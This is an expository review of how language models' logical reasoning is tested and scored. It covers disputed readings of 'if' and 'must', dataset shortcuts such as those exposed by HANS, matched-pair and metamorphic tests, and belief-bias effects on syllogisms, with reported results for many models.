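Z3 can guarantee that one formula follows from others, but not that the formulas capture the English sentences. The word "if" causes trouble most often. *LogicAsker* (2024), another collection of tests for individual rules, scores models by the classical reading of conditionals. Holliday and colleagues object that this can reverse the correct verdict. For example, on the classical reading, "No student will fail if she studies hard" means that no student either fails or does not study hard. It would therefore imply that every student studies hard, which is absurd.

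The classical reading also allows the inference from "if the match is struck, it will light" to "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". The 2024 models mostly rejected such inferences, as people do, so a test built on the classical reading would count those answers as errors.

Even modus ponens has a disputed case, due to the philosopher Vann McGee. Suppose only the Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics can still win a tournament, with chances of 80%, 18% and 2%. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors also probably won't win (82%). Modus ponens yields "if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will". But if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics have only a 10% chance (2 out of 20). The models that did best on the undisputed patterns all accepted this inference when they answered directly, and most still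 accepted it surprisingly often after written reasoning.

The words "must" and "may" cause similar problems when they express obligation and permission. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared five models on such inferences and on matching ones about what is certain or possible. In standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation, "You may travel to Japan" does not follow from "You may travel to Japan or France", but "You must tell the truth or lie" does follow from "You must tell the truth". Most people find the first inference good and the second strange, and Ozeki and colleagues set the expected answers accordingly. The models tended to accept both, so their answers did not fully match either deontic logic or most people's judgments.

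Their test also expects the answer that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", because what is obligatory is permitted. This answer is hard to defend on any standard. GPT-4o replied that "can choose to" makes taking care of your health optional, which is a reasonable reading of the English. When the prompt included a solved example of each pattern, GPT-4o's score on obligation and permission rose from 84% to 97%. The examples may have improved its reasoning, but they also revealed which standard the testers were using.

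Ozeki and colleagues also tested the four conditional patterns, and their counterparts with "all", in arguments such as "all first-year students are required to submit assignments; Mia is not required to; so Mia is not a first-year student". GPT-4o did well on modus ponens and affirming the consequent, worse on modus tollens, and worst on denying the antecedent. The last two patterns both contain negations, but only modus tollens is valid, so negation seems to have caused more errors than invalidity did. Again answering directly, GPT-4o got 78% of these arguments right when they concerned obligation and 63% when they concerned certainty. On inferences from a single premise, it instead did better with certainty and possibility (94%) than with obligation and permission (84%).

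In *RULEBREAKERS*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025) go further and score models by how people reason, even where the meaning of the logical words is not in dispute. In one example, the premises are that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that Anne is not in Sweden. The rule "A or B; not B; so A" yields the conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm, which conflicts with the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden. In earlier psychological experiments, most people did not draw conclusions like this if they recognised the conflict, so Chan and colleagues count "no" as the correct answer. Replacing Sweden with Germany gives an ordinary inference, for which the correct answer is "yes".

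Chan and colleagues built 12,800 such pairs, using this rule and modus tollens, and gave credit only when a model got both members right. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "yes" would score 0%. With direct answering, Llama 3 8B did best of seven models, at 61%. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B accepted all the ordinary inferences but also most of the others, and Gemma scored only 7% on the pairs. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these errors, because the researchers had removed any city that one or more of the models failed to place in the right country. The six models whose probabilities they could inspect were less confident, on average, when they wrongly said "yes" than when they rightly did (77% against 90% for Llama 3 8B). The conflict with geography therefore affected the models' probabilities, though often too little to change the answer.

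On the strict definition of validity, however, GPT-4o was right to say "yes" to the Stockholm argument. The argument has a valid form, so the meanings of "Stockholm" and "Sweden" do not matter. Holding those meanings fixed would not make the answer wrong either. Since Stockholm is in Sweden, the two premises cannot both be true, so they cannot be true while the conclusion is false. In their prompts, Chan and colleagues asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises or can be deduced from them, and in logic the answer to both questions is "yes".

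Scoring by formal logic has the advantages that everyone who applies it correctly reaches the same verdict, a program can check that verdict, and people's mistakes do not become part of the standard. If a test instead rewarded agreement with the participants in Wang and Shi's study, a model would score higher by accepting arguments that affirm the consequent.

The case for relying on human judgment is strongest for questions about meaning, because the main evidence for what words like "if", "or" and "may" mean is how people use them. A formal system that gets "if" wrong will give precise and checkable verdicts, but they will apply to a sentence with a different meaning. This supports Holliday and colleagues' use of specialists' considered judgments, but it does not make every common answer correct. Some people who affirm the consequent may be reading "if" as "if and only if", while others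 may be making a mistake, and counting their answers does not distinguish the two groups.

Chan and colleagues have a different, practical concern. Someone who hears both statements about Anne should suspect that one of them is false, not conclude that Anne is in Stockholm. They warn that training models on formal logic could make the models worse at noticing such conflicts. But someone can accept that the conclusion follows and still reject a premise, so a test could ask separately about what follows and what to believe. If asked whether both statements about Anne can be true, a model that knows where Stockholm is should answer "no", and the logician and the ordinary reader would agree on that answer.

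## Adversarial tests and matched pairs

Even when everyone agrees on the right answer, a model can reach it without making the inference by using a shortcut, a feature of the test items that predicts the answer. Researchers expose shortcuts by writing items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or by changing one thing in an item and comparing the model's answers to the two versions.

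### Shortcuts in inference datasets

Two large datasets from the 2010s, SNLI and MultiNLI, made the problem well known. To build them, online workers read a sentence, such as a photo caption, and wrote three more: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. A model received the original sentence (the premise) and one of the new ones (the hypothesis), and had to classify the relation between them as one of these three. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", for example, "There are animals outdoors" counts as definitely true. This is a looser standard than logical validity, since it relies on what "dogs" and "field" mean.

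*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier trained only on the hypotheses got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common answer would score about 35%. The workers' habits made the answers predictable. They often contradicted a premise by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no", and they often produced a true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found that a classifier trained only on hypotheses did better than always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

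A result like this proves that a test contains a shortcut, but not that a given model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test items into those their classifier had got right and wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard items may be harder for other reasons, but we would expect a 20-point gap if the model relied on the same clues. Deleting the easy items would not solve the problem. If the contradictions containing "no" were removed, for example, the word would become a sign that the hypothesis does not contradict the premise. Researchers still use classifiers given only the hypothesis to look for such clues, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

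*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents HANS, a test designed around a suspected shortcut in which models accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. This shortcut correctly accepts "The judge was paid by the actor, so the actor paid the judge", but also wrongly accepts "The actor was paid by the judge, so the actor paid the judge". HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One accepts any unbroken stretch of words from the premise, and the other accepts any complete clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". The test has 1,000 examples for each of 30 sentence templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of the templates.

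The four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right where the shortcuts work but mostly scored below 10% where they fail, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, a leading model at the time, got about 84% on MultiNLI. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" as a conclusion 49% of the time and never rejected "The lawyer danced". Neither conclusion follows, because a situation in which the doctor stayed and the lawyer sat still is a countermodel to both inferences.

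Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS, and 95 online workers averaged 76%. The workers found the sentences difficult, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no" (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors. The training data offer a better explanation. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the errors disappeared.

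Chat models do not learn from one such dataset, which makes their shortcuts harder to predict. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to answer as well as it could without any logical reasoning. Its score rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA2, two collections of exam questions widely used to measure logical reasoning. The increases are small enough to be chance, and the model may not have followed the instruction. Still, if most of its correct answers had depended on logical inference, the scores should have fallen. Its score did fall, from 32.2% to 28.6%, on a test that Chung and colleagues built by inserting unrelated everyday sentences into logical formulas. But guessing would have scored 25% on that test, so the score had little room to fall. Though GPT-3.5 is long superseded, the experiment is still a reason for caution about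 high scores on the two older tests.

### Scoring pairs of items

HANS can only catch shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A more general method is to make a small change to an existing test item and check how this affects the model's answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited test items so that the right answer changed. A contrast set consists of an item and its edited versions, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly.

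One of Gardner and colleagues' tasks was grammatical analysis. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes the demanding. A leading program got both members of such pairs right only 17.3% of the time, because it nearly always attached "with" to the same word, whatever came after it. On questions about short passages of text, another model scored 79.9% on the original items and 54.2% on the edited ones, and got every item in a set right 39.0% of the time. The edited items weren't much harder for people, whose scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets they checked.

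A metamorphic test, unlike a contrast set, changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "All birds can fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety can fly". Replacing the first premise with "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird" gives an equivalent argument, so a model that accepts one version and rejects the other has made a mistake. Testers can detect the mistake without knowing which answer is right, so they can easily generate thousands of tests. However, a model that answers "yes" to everything passes every metamorphic test, although it fails every contrast set with yes–no answers. When the right answers are available, it is therefore better to count the pairs in which both answers are correct.

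Zhou and colleagues did this with 3,091 pairs, letting the models write out their reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the original items right but only 56.8% of the pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored almost the same on the original items (73.5%) but better on the pairs (61.0%). The six models changed their answers about a third of the time when the conclusion took an equivalent but odd form, such as "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". They did so half as often after changes to the premises as a group, such as a new order or a repeated sentence. Few of the reported inconsistencies seem to come from faulty rewording. Zhou and colleagues found five false alarms in a sample of 360, though people inspected only the 54 that another language model had flagged.

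An average can hide this kind of instability completely. Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs, and each gets 70% right on the original wording and 70% on the new one:

| | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Unstable model | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The unstable model gets 30 pairs right only in the original wording and another 30 only in the new one, so its accuracy is still 70% on each wording. Chung and colleagues found a real example with multiple-choice questions. In one run, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 32.4%, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 32.2%. When they reordered the four options and gave credit only for questions answered correctly in every arrangement, Gemini scored 8.0% and GPT-4 Turbo 12.3%.

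### One rule at many sizes

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combine matched pairs with steadily larger problems. Their main task concerns people standing in a line. A model is given the sentences "Amy is in front of Bob", "Bob is in front of Cal" and "Cal is in front of Dan" in random order, and has to determine whether Amy is in front of Dan. The task needs only one rule, that if X is in front of Y and Y is in front of Z, then X is in front of Z. The inference isn't valid in the strict sense, because this rule depends on the meaning of "in front of", but the rule is the same for lines of any length. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of items at each length. The second item in each pair put some sentences in the converse form, such as "Bob is behind Amy", and changed the order of the sentences.

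Jiang and Zhai report three shares for each length: R for pairs with both answers right, D for both wrong and U for exactly one right. These are connected to ordinary accuracy as follows:

R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

The second equation holds because a pair with one right answer adds half as much to accuracy as a pair with two. Accuracy alone allows a wide range of values for R. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the new one, so R could have been anywhere from 42% to 70%. R was actually 54.6%, D was 12.6% and U was 32.9%. The new wording turned 278 right answers into wrong ones and 314 wrong answers into right ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

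GPT-4.1 did much better on short lines than on long ones. With four names, it got both answers right in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 names, it scored 77.5% on the original wording and 68.5% on the new wording, and got both right in 56.8% of pairs. Like GPT-5-mini, it had to answer directly.

Some of this instability would occur without any change in wording, because these models choose their words partly at random. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the identical prompt twice, its two answers agreed 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the two wordings. About three-quarters of its disagreements might therefore have occurred without any rewording. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 96.4% and 87.9%, so rewording accounted for a larger share of its disagreements. The converse sentences seem to be the main cause of the wording effect. Reshuffling the sentences alone changed the GPT models' accuracy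 by at most 1.4 points. Also putting every sentence into its converse form lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

Word choice mattered even more. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original items from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was right for only half of them.

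#### What the long lines measure

Jiang and Zhai point out that their questions admit a shortcut, because each one concerns the two people at the ends of the line. If the only sentence that mentions Amy puts her in front of somebody, a model can conclude that she is in front of everybody without following the chain. One of their sample prompts shows how the shortcut differs from valid inference. It describes a line of eight people, but one sentence reads "Mark is behind Donna" where the intended line has Mark in front of Donna. The sentences therefore allow the order Donna, Joseph, James, Andrew, Michelle, Heather, Charles, Mark. It no longer follows that Heather is in front of Michelle, but the shortcut still gives "yes". The models' high scores on short reworded lines suggest that the error is confined to the printed example.

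Because of the shortcut, a failure at 1,024 names doesn't measure how many steps of inference a model can chain together. The model could equally have failed to find the relevant sentence among a thousand others. Jiang and Zhai also tried a task with rules such as "if a and b, then c", in which a model must decide whether a given conclusion follows. GPT-4.1 got both wordings right in 90% of pairs with four rules and 36% with 32 rules. With 32 rules, all eight models they tested scored within four percentage points of chance on the original wording. But longer lists of rules required longer derivations and contained more irrelevant rules, so this task doesn't separate the two explanations either.

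A matched pair can expose a shortcut only if the change between its two items disrupts that shortcut. An early version of the line task had a different shortcut, because the prompt began by listing everyone's name in the correct order. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with these lists and 77.3% with shuffled ones. A smaller model trained on the ordered lists got nearly every item right in both wordings, so even the paired score didn't reveal the shortcut until the names were shuffled.

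#### The effect of written reasoning

Jiang and Zhai gave the line task to GPT-5.4 at four settings that control how much it reasons before answering. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4–1,024 names | Reworded, 4–1,024 names | Original, 2,048 names | Reworded, 2,048 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
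| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With up to 1,024 names, reasoning removed nearly all the errors. At 2,048 names, accuracy at high effort was still 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on the new wording, even though the model had enough room to finish its answers. Length can't fully explain the lower score, since the original items were just as long.

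The method of rewording also changed at this length. For the shorter lines in this experiment, the converse sentences were always the ones about people nearest the back, but at 2,048 names they could occur anywhere. When Jiang and Zhai spread the converse sentences along the shorter lines, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 82.6% to 74.9%, so they do not attribute the failure at 2,048 names to length alone.

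The low-effort row shows that a model can be consistent without being correct. At 2,048 names, GPT-5.4 at low effort gave the same answer to both wordings 82.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% at high effort, but it answered barely more than half of the reworded items correctly.

### Changing the stated rules

Andrieu and Sileo's pairs keep the premises and the conclusion the same and change only the rules for "necessarily" and "possibly", words that concern what holds in the worlds accessible from a given one. In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding in the current world. The conclusion is that every world accessible from the current one has access to some world where both are true. Both versions include the rule that every world has access to itself, and each adds one more rule.

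- **Access works both ways.** The conclusion follows. Any world accessible from the current one has access back to it, and the alarm is sounding there.
- **Two steps of access always amount to one.** The conclusion does not follow. Suppose that there are two worlds, that the current one has access to both, and that the other has access only to itself. If the alarm sounds only in the current world, the premise is true, but the other world has no access to a world with a sounding alarm.

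Time is an example of the rule about two steps when the accessible worlds are the present moment and all later ones. An alarm that is sounding now may have stopped for good by tomorrow.

In other pairs, the two items have opposite correct answers. For example, suppose the alarm sounds in every world accessible from the current one. It must also sound in every world accessible from those if any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. It need not if the only condition is that access works both ways. Suppose three worlds are in a row, each with access only to itself and its neighbours, and the first is the current world. The alarm can then sound in the first two worlds, which are the only ones accessible from the first, but not in the third, which is accessible from the second.

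Andrieu and Sileo balanced the test so that each rule makes the conclusion follow in half of the pairs. A model that ignored the formula and always answered "yes" when access works both ways and "no" when two steps amount to one would get both members right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half, and so score 50%. Random answers would score 25%. A model that ignored the stated rule would score 0%, because it would give the same answer to both members of each pair. Half of the 160 pairs concern access, and the other half, balanced in the same way, concern whether objects can appear or disappear between one world and the next.

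With direct answering, four of the five models scored below 50%: DeepSeek V4 Pro (2.5%), DeepSeek V4 Flash (4.4%), GPT-5.6 Luna (21.2%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (25.0%). The two DeepSeek models scored so far below random guessing that they must usually have given the same answer to both members of a pair. A larger set of 400 pairs about access confirms this: V4 Flash changed its answer in only 6.4% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.0%, losing marks mostly because it didn't give a plain "yes" or "no". When it gave a plain answer to both members of a pair, it got both right 89.7% of the time.

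Turning on written reasoning raised V4 Flash's score to 88.1%. It also raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the larger set about access from 18.2% to 63.7%. The way the prompt states a rule can also have a large effect. In a small trial with 50 pairs, Terra got 38% right when the prompt used terms such as "symmetric", 6% when it spelled out the same conditions in plain English, and 44% when it used formal notation. No format was best for all three models in the trial.

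The rules in these pairs concern a technical notion unfamiliar to most readers. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) instead gave familiar symbols new meanings. In Boolean algebra, the notation used for digital circuits, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One prompt defined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition, this expression means "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct under the usual meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition here, but in another item it rejected a non-standard definition of a NAND gate, a circuit component.

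On the items with redefined symbols or components, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% and Gemini 71.4%. ChatGPT did slightly worse on items about ambiguous hardware, and Claude and Gemini did just as badly on items with missing information, so these scores don't support Thota and colleagues' conclusion that the redefined items were the hardest for every model. The test has only 30 items, so one answer can change a score by many points, and the results are better evidence that such errors happen than of how often they do.

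Jiang and Zhai's experiments with invented words give a larger sample. Qwen3.5-27B was 87.1% accurate with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than". It did little better than guessing (54.6%) on reworded items with the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", although the prompt stated that one was the converse of the other. English grammar makes "less" the converse of "more", whatever "zorbic" means. For the directions, the model had only the stated rule, and none of the models Jiang and Zhai tested used it reliably when answering directly.

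### Persuasive fallacies

A model may also know an answer and abandon it when someone presents a bad argument. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, test this with factual questions, such as which element is the most abundant in the Earth's crust. The model first has to answer correctly (oxygen). It then has to withstand the bare claim that the answer is silicon. Only if it passes both steps does it face up to three rounds of argument for the false answer, each built on a particular fallacy. A hasty generalisation, for example, might argue that silicon must be the most abundant element because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The score after *k* rounds is:

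LFR@*k* = cases in which the model has not given a wrong answer after *k* arguments ÷ cases that passed the first two steps

An expression of uncertainty counts as resistance. In the Llama 3.1 family, the average score after three rounds rose with model size, from 59.8% for the smallest model to 77.2% for the largest. Scores varied far more between fallacies than between model sizes. On one set of questions, the largest Llama model resisted 90.4% of arguments that brought up an irrelevant point but only 19.3% of those that used a word in two senses. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, resisting 39.2% of them. DeepSeek-V3 resisted 90.4% of arguments on average. These models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

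It is also unclear how much of this is bad inference. Shen and colleagues used language models to write the arguments, and supplied them with invented facts as well as true ones to make the arguments persuasive. A model that gives in may have drawn a poor inference, or it may have wrongly believed false information and drawn a reasonable inference from it. The second step screens out models that believe a bare assertion, but not those that would believe invented evidence for it. Presenting the same invented facts in a valid argument would help to separate the two explanations, because if a model gave in just as often, the fallacy would not be the cause.

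### A missing rule or a limit on applying it

A person who can't keep track of 1,024 names may still understand what "in front of" means. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion, when limited memory or distraction can cause mistakes. Jiang and Zhai adapt this distinction to reasoning, but the condition they test is stricter than Chomsky's notion of competence because it requires correct answers for every problem size and every equivalent wording. A model that fails at 1,024 names fails the condition, though it may have the rule and only be unable to apply it to so much text.

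GPT-4.1's results on the front-and-behind task look like a limit of this kind, since it was almost perfect with four names and got steadily worse in longer lines. Qwen3.5-9B's results do not, because it got only 67.0% right with four names and 58.5% with eight, and length is unlikely to explain so many errors in lines that short. The explanation isn't certain even for GPT-4.1, because a model could handle short lines without using the general rule.

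Requiring a direct answer is also a restriction. V4 Flash usually followed stated rules when it could reason first, so its low score when answering directly can't show that the network lacked what it needed to follow them. But the model may follow such rules only by working through them in writing, and its direct answers may come from a different mechanism that the rules don't affect. Its direct answers and its written reasoning would then follow different unwritten rules, and a tester would have to examine each separately.

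Jiang and Zhai mention another distinction, from the cognitive scientists Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, between reasoning *to* an interpretation and reasoning *from* one. The models that simplified AB + A′B to B reasoned correctly from the wrong interpretation, so more practice in simplifying formulas would not have helped. One way to find where such an error begins is to ask a model to restate the definition before using it. If it restates the definition correctly and still answers B, the error is in applying the definition.

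The strongest behavioural evidence that a model lacks a rule would be errors on short items, in several wordings, with familiar words and enough room to reason. GPT-5.4's errors at 2,048 names don't meet these conditions, and neither do the errors in direct answers in Andrieu and Sileo's test. An error does the same damage to someone relying on the answer whatever its cause, but anyone trying to correct the model needs to know the cause. A model that can't apply a rule to long texts may need only more reasoning or shorter inputs, while one that lacks the rule has to learn it.

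## Tests that set plausibility against validity

Nonsense words keep a model's beliefs about the subject matter from affecting its answers. To find out whether those beliefs interfere with its judgments of validity, testers need valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones. They therefore vary, independently, whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether it is believable (or plausible) in its own right. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of each of the four combinations.

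| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk |
| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so a model that judges only the form will give them the same verdict. The argument about mice has true premises and a false conclusion, which proves that the one about roses is invalid too. The content effect is the change in a model's verdicts caused by the believability of the conclusion.

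Tests that set plausibility against validity come from psychology. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge whether syllogisms were valid. According to *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusion was unbelievable, but this effect was weaker.

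Rejecting the valid argument about whales is easier to excuse than accepting the invalid one about roses. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so someone who rejects the argument about whales may be objecting to "all mammals walk", even if the question was whether the conclusion follows.

### Early models compared with people

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new items for three tasks and gave them to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models mostly chose the completion that logically followed, and the researchers found no significant effect of believability on accuracy.

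Syllogisms were harder, and here believability affected people and all five models. The main error, which Evans and his colleagues had also found, was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most of the models depended more on the logic.

The third task was the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right answer is D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule. In Wason's experiments, most people chose the D, but many more chose the 3 than the 7. Choosing the 3 suggests they read the rule backwards, as in affirming the consequent. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least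 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

In Lampinen and colleagues' version, people did no better than chance overall. The models were generally more accurate than people and gained more from realistic rules.

This advantage may have a different cause from the errors on syllogisms, because the selection task has no believable or unbelievable conclusion. The drinking rule is also a norm, so participants look for people who break it and need not ask whether it is true. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates such norms from rules that pair letters and numbers arbitrarily, and argues that earlier studies of language models overlooked the distinction. Syllogisms give a cleaner test, because testers can change how believable the conclusion is without changing the argument's form.

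### Measuring the content effect

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tests ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,280 syllogisms, built from ten sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half the syllogisms have true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and half have false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". The paper also searches the models' activations for the cause of the conflation.

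Their measure compares accuracy in the four cells. Let V and I stand for valid and invalid arguments, and B and U for believable and unbelievable conclusions, so that VB is the accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions:

content effect = ½ [(VB − VU) + (IU − IB)]

When accuracies are expressed as fractions, the effect is 1 if believability alone determines the verdicts and 0 if believability makes no difference on average. A model that rejects every argument also has an effect of 0, because its accuracy is the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The measure therefore separates a content effect from a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid".

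The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the models.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.00 | 98.67 | 97.33 | 95.31 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.92 | 93.10 | 60.92 | 92.50 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.50 | 86.64 | 90.83 | 99.10 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.04 | 100.00 | 97.06 | 99.90 |
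| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the accuracy gap was 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 points for valid arguments and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points for invalid ones. The effect is the average of the two gaps, 34.81 points or 0.348. Written reasoning reduced it to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014, although the accuracies in the table give 0.018 for the second figure. Written reasoning reduced the effect significantly across all ten models.

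The two models made different errors, which the averages do not show. Qwen3-14B rarely made the typical human error of accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. Nearly all of its content effect came from rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, and it may have rejected some of these because their premises were false. Qwen2.5-32B made both kinds of error when it answered directly. When it reasoned in writing first, most of its remaining errors were of the human kind.

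Some of the valid arguments, such as "all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", also depend on the assumption that the classes have members. A model that followed modern logic strictly would reject them whether their conclusions were true or false. If a model made the assumption only when the conclusion was plausible, that would be a content effect, though a subtler one than ignoring the premises.

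### Why nonsense words can give the same average

Models can do equally well in ordinary English and in nonsense words, as they did on Rabern and colleagues' validity items, and still show a large content effect. Believability helps on some items and hurts on others, so its effects can cancel out in the average. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it averaged 99.0% correct in the two cells where belief agrees with logic and 64.2% in the two where they conflict, or 81.6% over all four. If it also got 82% of nonsense items right, comparing the averages would suggest that content made no difference.

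Arguments in ordinary English do not always set plausibility against validity either. Few people have a prior opinion on whether some human chased some donkey, so belief is unlikely to affect how they judge an argument about it. Rabern and colleagues also let their models reason in writing, which reduces any content effect.

Lampinen and colleagues used believable, unbelievable and nonsense conclusions in the same experiment. People and models leaned strongly towards "valid" when the conclusion was believable, somewhat towards "invalid" when it was unbelievable, and slightly towards "valid" when it was nonsense. Nonsense items are therefore a useful baseline, but they cannot replace items in which belief and logic conflict.

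### Later models and reasoning effort

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. For each model, they subtracted accuracy on items where belief and logic conflict from accuracy on items where they agree. The difference averaged 10.8 points, with less than 2 points for the best models and 46.9 for the weakest.

The large figures are hard to interpret because half of the 160 items used nonsense words, and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items on which belief and logic "agree" are invalid arguments, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they "conflict". A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. It would appear to have a bias of 52 points even if the subject matter had no effect on its answers.

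A test that uses only one of the four cells has a similar problem. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 Japanese syllogisms, all valid with unbelievable conclusions. The reasoning model GPT-5-nano got 98.84% right at medium reasoning effort but only 69.22% at minimum effort. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, got 7.18%. Because "yes" is always the right answer, these differences could reflect either reasoning overcoming belief or a change in how readily a model says "yes".

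Beliefs can also interfere when a model has to revise a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) studies general rules that allow exceptions, and what models do when new evidence conflicts with their earlier beliefs. It reports a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and finds that extended reasoning suppresses this bias in Qwen3-32B. Revising a belief is a different task from judging validity, so this is only indirect evidence about syllogisms, but it is consistent with Bertolazzi and colleagues' results.

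### A competition to remove the effect

In early 2026, teams in Task 11 of SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, competed to build systems that judge syllogisms without a content effect. The organisers provided training examples in English only. Systems had to judge validity in English in one part and in twelve languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, in another. In two further parts, which added irrelevant premises, systems also had to pick out the premises that the conclusion depended on.

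For the parts without irrelevant premises, the score combined accuracy with a content effect, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the formulas, which in the notation used above are:

effect = ¼ (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + effect))

Unlike Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure, this one also counts differences between valid and invalid arguments. It ignores the direction of each difference, so opposite differences cannot cancel out.

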